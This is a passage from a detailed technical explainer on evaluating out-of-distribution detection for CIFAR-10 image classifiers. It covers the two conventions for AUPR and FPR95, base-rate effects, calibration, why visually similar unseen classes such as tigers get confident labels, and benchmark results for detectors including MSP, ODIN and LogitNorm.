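The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) does depend on which images count as positives. It is closely related to the average precision that Ahmed and Courville used, and the same formula can estimate it. With the OOD images as positives, the list starts from the lowest confidence, and the precisions at the four OOD images are 1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, which average 80%. With the ID images as positives, the list starts from the highest confidence and the average is 89%. Careful researchers therefore report both,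 usually as AUPR-Out and AUPR-In.

AUPR also depends on the share of test images that are positives. Random guessing scores about 50% on a test with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, but about 1% if only one image in a hundred is a positive.

### The two meanings of FPR95

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the cut-off that correctly identifies 95% of the positives. If OOD images are the positives, FPR95 is the share of ID images flagged by mistake when the cut-off flags 95% of the OOD images. If ID images are the positives, it is the share of OOD images accepted by mistake when the cut-off accepts 95% of the ID images.

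The two FPR95 figures differ widely on the eight images, even though the network and the AUROC are the same. With only four images of each kind, reaching 95% means getting all four right. To flag every OOD image, the cut-off must be just above 0.95, which also flags one of the four ID images, so FPR95 is 25%. To accept every ID image, the cut-off must be just below 0.60, which also accepts three of the four OOD images, so FPR95 is 75%.

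The two versions also depend on different images. When OOD images are the positives, the cut-off depends on the 5% of them that the network labels most confidently. Five CIFAR-100 classes contain that many images, so a few classes that the network confidently mislabels can raise the figure sharply. The cut-off depends instead on the 5% of CIFAR-10 images labelled least confidently when ID images are the positives. A typical network misclassifies about 5% of CIFAR-10, and many of those errors are likely to be among its least confident answers.

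Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUPR once with ID images as positives and once with OOD images as positives. *OpenOOD v1.5* treats OOD images as positives and says it follows Hendrycks and Gimpel. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, list the Hendrycks and Gimpel paper among those that treat ID images as positives. They list the first version of OpenOOD there too, so FPR95 figures from the two versions may not be comparable. Some papers don't state which convention they use.

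Both conventions are still in use. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts OOD images accepted as ID, as Liang and colleagues did. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which deals with graphs instead of photographs, counts ID samples flagged as OOD. Readers have to check which definition a paper uses before interpreting its FPR95 figures.

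### When unseen images are rare

*RankOOD*, which proposes a new detector, reports that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scored by MSP against CIFAR-100 has an AUROC of 87.19% and an FPR95 of 53.08%. The paper does not state which images count as positives, but its baseline averages match those in *OpenOOD v1.5*, which treats OOD images as positives, so *RankOOD* almost certainly does the same. If so, MSP flags 53.08% of CIFAR-10 images when the threshold is set to catch 95% of CIFAR-100 images.

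By a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel offered, and themselves called debatable, an AUROC between 80% and 90% is "good". Now suppose that a system receives 10,000 images, of which 100 show unseen classes. The detector catches 95 of the 100. It also flags 53.08% of the 9,900 ordinary images, which is about 5,255 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 5{,}255} \approx 1.8\%$$

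Someone checking the alarms would look at about 55 ordinary pictures for every unfamiliar one. If half of the 10,000 images were from unseen classes, the same detector at the same cut-off would raise 4,750 real alarms and 2,654 false ones. About 64% of the alarms would then be real. The AUROC and FPR95 are the same in both cases.

A reader who assumed the opposite convention would get a very different result from the same published number, and only one of the two results is right. Under that convention, the detector would flag only 5% of the ordinary images, or 495, and miss 53 of the 100 unseen ones. Of its 542 alarms, 47 would be correct, or about 9%.

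*What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when OOD images are rare and recommends AUPR for such cases. But AUPR helps only if the test contains OOD images in a realistic proportion. The standard test uses roughly equal numbers of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, so its AUPR is also too optimistic for a system that rarely receives OOD images.

FPR95 also varies more than AUROC. Across three training runs, the MSP's standard deviation is 4.86 points in FPR95 and 0.33 in AUROC. In the example, a difference of 4.86 points is about 480 false alarms. The energy score's AUROC on this pair is 86.36%, nearly the same as the MSP's, but its FPR95 is 66.60%, which would mean about 1,340 more false alarms.

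*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, points out that a detector with no information has an FPR95 of about 95%, because catching 95% of the positives at random means also flagging 95% of everything else. An FPR95 of 53% should therefore be compared with 95%, rather than with 100% or with the 50% that marks guessing on the AUROC scale.

### Choosing a cut-off in advance

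FPR95 assumes someone can set the cut-off by looking at the test images. When OOD images are the positives, this raises the same problem as tuning a detector on the test images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that researchers often choose a new cut-off for each OOD set, while a real system must use one cut-off for everything it receives.

They tried the alternative on two detectors trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN and SNGP. For each detector, they used CIFAR-100 to set one cut-off, chosen so that the share of CIFAR-10 images wrongly flagged equalled the share of CIFAR-100 images missed. That share was about 20% for ODIN and 16% for SNGP. They then ran the detectors on other collections with the same cut-offs. ODIN missed 0.5% of the TIN images but 17% of the house numbers, while SNGP missed 3% of the TIN images and less than 1% of the house numbers.

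When the cut-off was set without any out-of-distribution images, so that it wrongly flagged 5% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN missed 51% of the house numbers. Its AUROC on house numbers was about 90%, from which a reader would hardly expect a reasonable-looking cut-off to miss half of them.

### Ranking and calibration

AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 depend only on the order of the confidences. Suppose a second network gives each of the eight images a confidence of 0.9 plus a tenth of the first network's confidence. The ID images now get 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and 0.960, and the OOD images get 0.995, 0.980, 0.970 and 0.940. The order is the same, so the AUROC is still 81% and every other ranking measure is unchanged, but the average confidence on the OOD images has risen from 71% to 97%.

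Real networks can come close to this. A network that Hendrycks and Gimpel trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, higher than their CIFAR-10 network's, yet the AUROC was 90%. On typeset letters, its average confidence was 92% and the AUROC was 85%.

Calibration is how closely a network's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. No answer is right on unseen classes, so the network's calibration error equals its average confidence. An average of 71% overstates its accuracy by 71 points. Some error is unavoidable because the MSP cannot fall below 10% with ten classes. *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) treats this minimum, one divided by the number of classes, as the ideal confidence on OOD images.

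Average confidence on unseen classes is not enough to judge a network either. A temperature of 1000 brings it close to the ideal 10%, but also lowers confidence on familiar classes, such as cats and ships, to about 10%. The probabilities then badly understate how often the network is right about those classes. A reader needs both the ranking and the level of confidence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images.

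Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed a measure that takes the level into account, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It averages the two kinds of error over all cut-offs between 0 and 1. If one minus the confidence serves as the OOD score, the definition simplifies to

$$\text{AUTC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - (\text{mean ID confidence} - \text{mean OOD confidence})\right)$$

An AUTC of 0 is perfect, and 0.5 means the two averages are equal. The first toy network scores 0.41 and the second 0.49, so AUTC distinguishes two networks that have the same AUROC. But AUTC uses only the gap between the two averages, so it gives the same score to a network with averages of 60% and 40% as to one with 95% and 75%. Its inventors add that it rewards scores close to 0 and 1, which may be undesirable if the scores are meant to be accurate probabilities.

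### The network's own mistakes

The standard AUROC also counts every CIFAR-10 test image as familiar, including those the network gets wrong. Suppose the ID image at 0.60 in the toy set is a blurry cat that the network labelled "dog". Low confidence is then the right response, but this image causes all three lost pairs. Without it, the AUROC would be 100%.

The effect is smaller in the real test. The classifiers in *OpenOOD v1.5* are about 95% accurate on CIFAR-10. If their confidence were no different on the 5% they misclassify than on CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC for that 5% would be 50%. The AUROC for the correctly classified images would then have to be about 89% to produce the published 87%, and that two-point difference is larger than the gap between many published methods.

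Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, instead propose counting correctly classified images as known and both ID errors and OOD images as unknown. They plot the error rate among the accepted images (the risk) against the share of images accepted (the coverage) and measure the area under the curve; a smaller area is better. If the classifier gets the blurry cat wrong, a cut-off of 0.9 on the toy set accepts four of the eight images, and one of those four answers is wrong, so the coverage is 50% and the risk is 25%.

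They trained networks on 40 CIFAR-100 classes and measured how well confidence scores separated correct answers from errors on those same classes. The area, multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better), was 75 for the plain MSP, 89 for ODIN and 163 for OpenMax, a replacement for softmax that also estimates the probability of an unknown class. ODIN and OpenMax were designed for unfamiliar images, but both made ordinary mistakes harder to spot. The grouping therefore matters, because a user who wants to avoid wrong answers of any kind could be worse off with a detector that has a better AUROC on unseen classes.

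### What a full report would add

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) reports histograms of confidence and the average MSP alongside AUROC and FPR95, because those two measures show only how well the confidences are ordered. A full report on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 would include the histogram and the average for both datasets. The histogram is needed because an average of 70% could mean that every unseen image gets 70%, or that two thirds get nearly 100% and the rest about 10%. A cut-off at 90% would reject every image in the first case but only a third of them in the second.

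Two other easily computed figures are the share of images with confidence above 0.9 and the share above 0.99. Reported for both collections, they show how much of each would pass if a user set the cut-off at those values without having seen any OOD images. They also show how often the network is nearly certain about something it has never learned, which is what most people want to know from the test.

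A report should break down the same shares by class, since leopards and oak trees are very different tests. Each CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test images, so these rates are imprecise. If every class had a true rate of 20%, the highest measured rate among the hundred classes would still be around 30% by chance. Small differences between classes therefore mean little, but a rate of 60% for a single class would be far too high to be chance.

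## Why visually similar unseen classes get confident labels

A network that labels a tiger "cat" with 99% confidence has given a wrong answer, but 99% may still be a sensible number for the question it learned to answer. For an image $x$ and any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, such as "cat", the rules of probability give

$$p(\text{cat}\mid x) = p(\text{cat}\mid x,\ \text{one of the ten}) \times p(\text{one of the ten}\mid x)$$

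The identity holds because every cat belongs to one of the ten classes. The first factor on the right, the forced-choice probability, is the probability of "cat" assuming the image shows one of the ten. The second, the membership probability, is the probability that the image does show one of the ten. For a sharp photograph of a tiger, the forced-choice probability of "cat" could be close to 100%, because the other nine classes fit much worse. The membership probability should be close to zero, and so should the product.

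Softmax estimates only the forced-choice probability. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) writes the softmax output as the probability of a class given the image and given that the class is familiar. A separate familiarity score ranks images by how likely that second condition is to hold. Many papers omit the condition and write "the probability of the class given the image", which makes the softmax output look as if it already includes the probability that the class is familiar.

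The training images carry no information about membership. All 50,000 of them show one of the ten classes, so a constant membership probability of 100% would be right every time. The correct value also depends on what else the system will receive. If $\pi$ is the share of incoming images that show one of the ten classes, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\text{one of the ten}\mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p_{\text{in}}(x)}{\pi\, p_{\text{in}}(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

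Here $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ measure how common an image like $x$ is among the familiar and unseen classes, respectively. Suppose blurry pictures of striped animals are 20 times as common among the unseen classes as among the familiar ones. If half of all incoming images show unseen classes, the membership probability for such a picture is about 5%. If only one in a hundred does, the probability is about 83%, even though the picture and the softmax output are the same.

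Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved more generally, in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, that no detection method can guarantee better results than chance without some assumption about which unfamiliar images matter. Anyone who tests on CIFAR-100 implicitly makes such an assumption by using its hundred classes to represent all unfamiliar images.

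Some confident labels make sense if we assume the image belongs to one of the ten classes, but others don't. Under that assumption, "cat" is clearly the best label for a striped animal with a cat's face. But no fact determines which of the ten classes an orange would belong to, and CIFAR-10 has no similar images from which a network could learn an answer. Labeling an orange "frog" with high confidence is an extrapolation, and it is hard to name a question that this label would answer well.

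### The tiger example in numbers

The table shows how softmax converts made-up logits for a tiger image into probabilities. In each row, the eight classes other than cat and dog have a logit of 0.

| Image | Cat logit | Dog logit | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 9 | 4 | 99.2% |
| Fox | 9 | 8 | 73% |
| Clear photograph of a cat | 14 | 4 | 99.995% |
| Cat that looks rather like a dog | 14 | 10 | 98.2% |

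The tiger's cat logit is 5 lower than the clear cat's, which is a large gap, but the two MSPs differ by only 0.8 percentage points. The difference is small because softmax probabilities can't exceed 100%, and both are already above 99%. The gap is easier to see in the probability left for the other nine classes, which is about 0.77% for the tiger and 0.005% for the cat, a ratio of nearly 150 to 1.

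This squeezing doesn't lower the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, because the clear cat still ranks above the tiger. The doglike cat does lower it, because it ranks below the tiger. Its cat logit is as high as the clear cat's, but its high dog logit brings its MSP down to 98.2%. A cut-off at 99% would accept the tiger and reject the doglike cat.

The fox has the same cat logit as the tiger but a much lower MSP, because it resembles two of the ten classes about equally. MSP would flag this fox, but only because the network splits probability between two wrong labels. When an unseen class resembles exactly one familiar class, there is no second high logit to lower the MSP.

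Using logits instead of probabilities gains detectors little in practice, even though the maximum logit would put both cats above the tiger. The energy score, which also keeps the overall level of the logits, had a slightly lower AUROC than MSP in the published results for this pair of datasets. One reason may be that the loss depends only on the gaps between logits, so training never fixes their overall level. Any drop in that level on unseen classes is a side effect of training and isn't guaranteed for a tiger.

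### What training rewards

Training lowers a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If the correct logit exceeds each of the other nine by the same margin $m$, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + 9e^{-m}\right)$$

The loss is 0.059 at a margin of 5, where the label is already right, and 0.0004 at a margin of 10. It never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers it slightly. One way to enlarge every margin is to multiply all the logits by a constant above 1. Multiplying them by 1.5 changes none of the network's labels, but it raises the tiger's MSP from 99.2% to 99.94%.

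Weight decay, which penalises large weights, and the fixed length of training limit this growth, but neither specifically limits the cat logit on tigers. The training loss never penalises a high cat logit on a tiger, so features that raise the cat logit on cats will also raise it on other animals that have them.

The features a network learns also matter, and training rewards those that help tell the ten classes apart. The shape of the ears and muzzle separates cats from dogs, and fur separates both from trucks. Orange and black stripes are nearly useless for this because no two of the ten classes differ mainly by their stripes. A network may still have features that respond to stripes, but the loss does little to encourage them.

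Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect with fewer classes in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, then showed it dogs. The network was about 95% accurate on its three classes, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

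A network trained on all ten classes has to separate cats from dogs, so it must keep some features that the three-class network did not need. It also has to distinguish six kinds of animal, which should preserve more detail about animals in general. The three-class result is therefore an extreme case, but it shows that the overlap between two classes depends on which other classes the network had to learn, as well as on how alike the two look.

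### The absence of familiar features

*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) summarises the familiarity hypothesis of Dietterich and Guyer (2022) as the idea that a classifier detects unknown objects mainly by the absence of familiar features, not by the presence of new ones. For example, a network with no features for stripes could still detect that a tiger is unknown if the tiger lacked some of the usual features of a cat.

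The argument starts from the way the last layer computes a logit. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$z_{\text{cat}} = \sum_j w_{\text{cat},j}\, h_j$$

An image of an oak tree activates few of the features with large positive weights for "cat" or any other class, so all ten logits stay low. An image of a tiger activates many of the cat features, and the stripes lower the "cat" logit only if some feature responds to them and has a negative weight for that class.

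In one of several tests, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many features exceeded a value of 1 for each image. Images from the six known classes averaged about ten such features and images from the other four classes averaged about six, so the unfamiliar images produced weaker responses overall.

They then looked for the cause of the lower logits, using larger photographs with each object outlined. They blurred the object in each familiar photograph to see which features responded to it, and they divided the features into four groups. In the unseen image with the lowest maximum logit, the four groups together reduced the logit by about 7.5 compared with a typical familiar image. About 6.2 of this came from features that normally respond to the object and count in favour of the class. These features also accounted for nearly all the variation in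 the score across all 857 unseen images.

The hypothesis also predicts false alarms when a familiar object is partly hidden. The AUROC for separating familiar from unseen objects was 67% with ordinary photographs and fell to 54% when the familiar objects were blurred. The opposite error, missing an unfamiliar object, should occur when a picture also contains a familiar one, because the familiar object supplies all the features the score depends on.

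Dietterich and Guyer also expected the maximum logit to beat the Mahalanobis distance, which gives weight to features whether or not they matter for a particular class. It did on their six-and-four split of CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 88% against 60%. On the CIFAR-100 test, however, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that Mahalanobis beat MSP on all six of their convolutional networks, the standard kind of image classifier, with averages of 88.8% and 86.6%. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, since a distance can also reflect missing features, but it makes the ranking of the scores weak evidence for it.

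*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* compared two ways of fitting larger pictures into the CIFAR-10 format. Pictures shrunk whole were harder to detect as unfamiliar than pictures cropped to size. This gives the hypothesis some support, because cropping destroys an object's overall shape. But cropping also changes the scale and texture of what remains, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiar features.

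Two replies accept much of this account and try to address what it leaves out. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors based only on familiar features will consistently miss anomalies that consist of something new, and proposes treating whatever the familiar features cannot explain as evidence of novelty. A tiger illustrates the problem because it has nearly all of a cat's features, plus stripes.

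In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the information loss to the last layer. They hypothesize that small weights, which help the network choose among known classes, also suppress information about whether an image belongs to any of them. For example, a stripe feature with a value of 3 and a weight of 0.01 would add only 0.03 to the logit. A detector that used only the logits would miss the stripes, but one that examined the features before they were multiplied by the weights could still find them. Their detector uses the features from both before and after this multiplication, and it did worse when they removed either set.

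If the network never learned a feature for stripes, no score computed from its features can recover one, but if it learned the feature and gave it a tiny weight, a better score could help without further training.

### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues argue more broadly that a classifier trained only on its own classes is the wrong tool for detecting others, and that better scores won't fix this. MSP and similar scores measure uncertainty about which label is right, but a detector has to decide whether any of the labels is right. In the identity above, these methods use the forced-choice probability in place of the membership probability.

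The substitution can fail in both directions. Some familiar images are ambiguous, like the doglike cat. Li, Lu and colleagues selected ImageNet photographs to which human annotators had given several valid labels. Logit-based scores separated these familiar images from images of unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Conversely, the networks were confident about some images that fit no label, including close-ups of striped surfaces.

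Feature-based scores measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. Li, Lu and colleagues tested how well such features separate familiar from unfamiliar images by training a linear classifier on labelled examples of both. They treated any remaining error as unavoidable for every detector that uses those features. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, this error was more than 5 points of AUROC on a difficult set of unseen ImageNet classes.

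Most detectors do worse than this limit because they have no way to identify which features to use. When Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated a particular unfamiliar set, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set were often poor for another, so choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images.

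They raise a similar objection to methods that measure uncertainty about the network's weights, for example by comparing several trained networks. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows and would disappear with unlimited photographs of the ten classes, but the network would be just as likely to encounter an unseen class such as tigers.

Balachandran partly answers this in the 2026 study of leaked classes described earlier. The networks in that study were trained on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. When Balachandran tested them on unseen images from other collections, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 94% to 100%. The better of two detectors fitted only to familiar images reached 64% to 100%. So the features of those networks nearly always contained the necessary information, and the difficulty was finding it without labels.

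Balachandran also gives a simple mathematical reason, which applies when the familiar and unfamiliar features form clouds of the same shape. The AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector then depends on the distance between the centres of the two clouds, not on the direction from one to the other. A classifier trained on labelled tigers and cats can concentrate on the one direction that separates them, but a detector fitted without tiger images has no basis for favouring that direction, so variation in every other direction adds noise to its score.

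This supports the practical side of the objection but qualifies the claim about missing features. It also leaves open how much harm comes from using the forced-choice probability in place of the membership probability on CIFAR-10. The two are different quantities, but they can be correlated. Many unseen images share features with several familiar classes or with none, so their MSPs tend to be lower. Without this correlation, MSP could not reach an AUROC of about 87% on CIFAR-100. The correlation is weakest for classes like the tiger, which closely resemble a single familiar class. The objection is right that MSP is not defined as a membership probability, but that does little to establish how often MSP will be useful.

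### High confidence far from the training data

A well-known mathematical result describes a separate failure. Hein and colleagues proved, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, that a common type of network becomes almost certain about inputs that are extreme enough. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one on unchanged, so a network of such units is made of linear pieces. If someone multiplies every number in an input by a growing factor $\alpha$, the input eventually stays within one piece, where each logit follows a straight line:

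$$z_i = a_i\,\alpha + b_i$$

Unless two classes tie for the steepest slope, the gap between the logit with the steepest slope and the others keeps growing, and that class's probability approaches 100%. This holds regardless of what the original input showed.

The classifier labels a tiger confidently because the tiger's features are close to those of familiar images. The theorem from Hein and colleagues doesn't explain this error, because it concerns inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, and pixel values have a fixed range. A method that lowers confidence with distance from the training data could fix the failure they describe and still label the tiger confidently.

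### Errors on particular classes

*Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest published figure for tigers. With a cut-off that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, a detector called SSD+ accepted 48 of the 100 tiger images in the CIFAR-100 test set as cats, about half the acceptance rate for CIFAR-10 images. SSD+ was one of the best detectors available, with an AUROC of 93.4% for CIFAR-100 as a whole, so a good overall figure can hide a very high error rate on one class.

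SSD+ uses the Mahalanobis distance, so the 48 tigers are images that lie close to cats in the network's features, not images with high softmax probabilities. Softmax would also be expected to give such images a confident "cat" label. With only 100 images, the rate is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Li, Chen and colleagues also chose the tiger as an example because it was one of the largest errors, so it can't be used to estimate the rate for a typical class.

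Their own detector, MOOD, accepted only two of the tigers, which shows that most of the tiger images contain enough detail to tell them from cats, even at 32 by 32 pixels. Over the twelve pairs of unseen and familiar classes they compared, MOOD reduced such errors by 79% on average. Its network had first learned from a much larger image collection, so the improvement doesn't show what training on CIFAR-10 alone could achieve.

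Cats may be an especially weak point. In Balachandran's experiments, detectors scored real cats as rather unfamiliar even when the reference set included cats. The better detector's AUROC for cats was 78% on one network and 76% on another, although a class in the reference set should score near 50% or below. Balachandran concluded that cats lie at the edge of the familiar region in feature space. If the same is true of SSD+, a cut-off that accepts most real cats has to be loose near that edge, so it would also accept tigers.

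The evidence for vehicles is less direct. A CIFAR-10 network would probably be overconfident about buses, streetcars and pickup trucks, given the poor hold-out result for automobiles and the vehicle errors that Fort and colleagues found in the reverse test. But neither result gives a rate of overconfidence for those classes.

Confident errors also occur on classes that don't obviously resemble the training classes. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small network, LeNet-5, to distinguish only automobiles from trucks. It labelled dogs "truck", with confidence scores distributed nearly the same way as those for real trucks. The pictures clearly showed dogs, so mislabelled data could not explain the result. With only two vehicle classes to learn, the network presumably relied on a few features that happened to have the same values for dogs as for trucks. A ten-class network has to use more varied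 features, which should make such errors less common.

Fort and colleagues found milder cases with a much stronger network, trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers. The digits it scored as most familiar included a "2", a "5" and a "6" in wiggly lettering that made them look like worms. Another, on a deep blue background, looked like a cloud. House numbers as a class look little like worms or clouds, but a few individual pictures shared their shapes or colours.

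### How far similarity explains the errors

It's tempting to explain all these errors by saying that the images look alike. Testing this requires a measure of similarity that doesn't come from the detector itself. Winkens and colleagues turned the confusion rates described earlier into such a measure, the confusion log probability. For $n$ images of unseen classes,

$$\text{CLP} = \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\ \sum_{k=1}^{10} \bar{p}_k(x)\right)$$

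where $\bar{p}_k(x)$ is the average probability that their networks, which had labels for all the classes, give to familiar class $k$. A value closer to zero means greater similarity. The measured rates correspond to about −2.4 for CIFAR-100 and −8.1 for house numbers. Within CIFAR-100, leopards come out at about −1.9 and oak trees at about −5.3.

These values correctly rank CIFAR-100 as harder to detect than house numbers, but they are a poor guide to how much harder it is. When the networks have labels for everything, CIFAR-100 images are about 300 times as likely as house numbers to be mistaken for a familiar class. If similarity were the whole explanation, house numbers should therefore have been almost trivial to detect. But on the six convolutional networks of Mukhoti and colleagues, the average AUROC for MSP was only 91% on house numbers, compared with 87% on CIFAR-100.

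The leopard figure supports the same conclusion. Networks trained with leopard labels mistook only about 15% of leopards for one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. If tigers are about as distinctive, true visual ambiguity explains only a minority of the 48 tigers that SSD+ accepted, and a network trained to tell tigers from cats could have distinguished the rest.

Mukhoti and colleagues trained an image generator to produce pictures that look like the training images but show something else. The pictures had to stay close to training images by a measure known to agree with human judgements of visual similarity. They also had to make a group of separately trained classifiers disagree, which the team took as a sign that a picture belonged to none of the familiar classes. The team avoided pictures with extreme disagreement because those no longer looked like CIFAR-10.

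On these generated images, the average MSP AUROC for the same six networks fell to 79%. For all six, detection was harder on the generated images than on CIFAR-100, and harder on CIFAR-100 than on house numbers, which is good evidence that visual similarity makes detection more difficult. The size of the effect is less certain because no one labelled the generated images by hand, and disagreement among classifiers doesn't prove that an image shows nothing familiar. If some of them look like cats or ships, the networks' confidence would be reasonable and the 79% would understate how well MSP detects unfamiliar images.

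In *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, Lang (2024) groups unseen classes by the number of steps between them and the training classes in a hierarchy of class names, a measure of closeness that needs no classifier. Lang calls the confident confusion of very similar classes the "familiarity trap", and cites earlier findings that unseen classes are harder to detect when they are closer in meaning to the training classes.

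Li, Lu and colleagues used BERT, a language model, to measure how similar class names are. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines from CIFAR-100 and to put everything else in a third class, with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The network put bottles and cans in the third class but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Names can mislead, however, because "mouse" often appears near "keyboard" in writing where it means the computer device, not the animal in the photographs.

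These measures give one number to each pair of classes, so they cannot explain why errors can be lopsided, as they were for automobiles and trucks in the hold-out experiments. The explanation has to include which class the network learned and which features the rest of its training encouraged.

Li, Chen and colleagues provide another check, using twelve difficult pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Each detector learned from images of one class alone and then had to flag images of the other. CSI, an older detector, had an AUROC of 67% for cats against dogs, 69% for deer against horses and 72% for trucks against automobiles, all pairs that a person would expect to be hard. But CSI also reached only 74% for airplanes against automobiles, lower than its 79% for cats against horses. With MOOD, deer against horses rose to 100%, while cats against dogs reached only 75.5%.

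These detectors weren't built on a ten-way classifier, so the figures don't transfer directly to the CIFAR-100 test. They do show that appearance alone doesn't determine how hard a pair is to separate. Deer and horses were equally similar in both cases, but one network had features that separated them and the other did not. In the same way, a tiger's resemblance to a cat makes a confident error more likely because it raises the chance that the features a network happened to learn won't separate the two.

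## Results for networks trained on the ten classes alone

The standard experiment uses the three ResNet-18 networks from *OpenOOD v1.5*, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 alone. They label about 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Several later papers reuse these networks, which makes detectors easier to compare.

The table gives AUROC in percent, taken from the compilation published with *RankOOD* at CVPR 2026. The last column shows results for the reverse test, which uses networks trained on CIFAR-100.

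| Method | CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 unseen | CIFAR-10 network, house numbers unseen | CIFAR-100 network, CIFAR-10 unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 74.11 | 73.46 | 76.48 |
| ODIN | 82.18 | 84.58 | 78.18 |
| Energy score | 86.36 | 91.79 | 79.05 |
| MSP | 87.19 | 91.46 | 78.47 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 88.83 | 91.84 | 77.75 |
| RankOOD | 89.11 | 94.70 | 78.84 |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.73 | 92.67 | 77.02 |
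| CRAFT | 90.18 | 94.94 | 78.67 |
| LogitNorm | 90.95 | 98.25 | 74.57 |

Only the RankOOD and CRAFT rows are new; the compilation takes the rest from OpenOOD. RankOOD and CRAFT come from largely the same research group, and RankOOD's networks trained for 500 passes through the data instead of the usual 100, so the comparison is not quite even.

On CIFAR-100, only four of the 21 other scores in the compilation that leave the trained network unchanged do better than plain MSP, one of them by just 0.02 points. The three that are clearly better all use the features. Relative Mahalanobis, which subtracts the distance to the overall centre, gains about five points over the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which reaches only 83.59%.

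### Why ODIN and ASH trail plain MSP

ODIN differs from MSP in its temperature and its small shift to the pixels, and the published numbers can be used to roughly separate their effects. At a very high temperature and without the pixel shift, ODIN would rank images by how far the top logit is above the average of the others. Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Shadows*, applied this score to the OpenOOD networks and got 87.5%, averaged over CIFAR-100 and TIN, compared with 88.0% for MSP and 82.9% for ODIN. The temperature therefore seems to lower the average by about half a point, and the pixel shift is the most likely cause of the remaining 4.6-point drop.

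ODIN's shift is meant to raise confidence more on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. That may fail for a tiger if a small shift is enough to make the network more confident that it is a cat. But resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because ODIN also does worse than MSP on house numbers. On handwritten digits, ODIN does better than MSP, by 95.24% to 92.63%.

ASH sets a large share of an image's weaker features to zero and computes a score from the rest, usually the energy score. *OpenOOD v1.5* notes that ASH does very well on ImageNet and less well on the CIFAR sets, but does not test why. One clue in the table is that ASH does badly on both unseen sets when the network was trained on ten classes. With the CIFAR-100 network, it comes within two points of MSP, and on house numbers it beats MSP 85.60% to 78.42%.

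So the problem may come from the features of a ten-class network. Dietterich and Guyer found that familiar images activated more features strongly than unfamiliar ones. ASH keeps the same share of features for every image, which could erase much of that difference. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation on CIFAR-10.

### How LogitNorm changes training

LogitNorm keeps the ordinary classifier but changes its training loss. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, start by splitting the list of logits $z$ into a length and a direction:

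$$z = \lVert z\rVert\,\hat z, \qquad \lVert z\rVert = \sqrt{z_1^2 + \dots + z_{10}^2}$$

The direction $\hat z$ of the logit vector determines the predicted class, and its length affects only the confidence. In ordinary training, however, lengthening the vector still lowers the loss on images the network already labels correctly. For a cat photograph with logits of 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for the rest, doubling every logit cuts the cross-entropy loss from 0.067 to 0.0025.

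LogitNorm removes this reward by rescaling the logits to a fixed length $s$ before computing the loss for the correct class $y$:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{s z_y/\lVert z\rVert}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{s z_j/\lVert z\rVert}}$$

With $s = 5$, chosen for illustration, the cat photograph has a loss of 0.18 both before and after the doubling. The network can reduce this loss only by changing the proportions between the logits, for example by lowering the dog logit relative to the cat logit.

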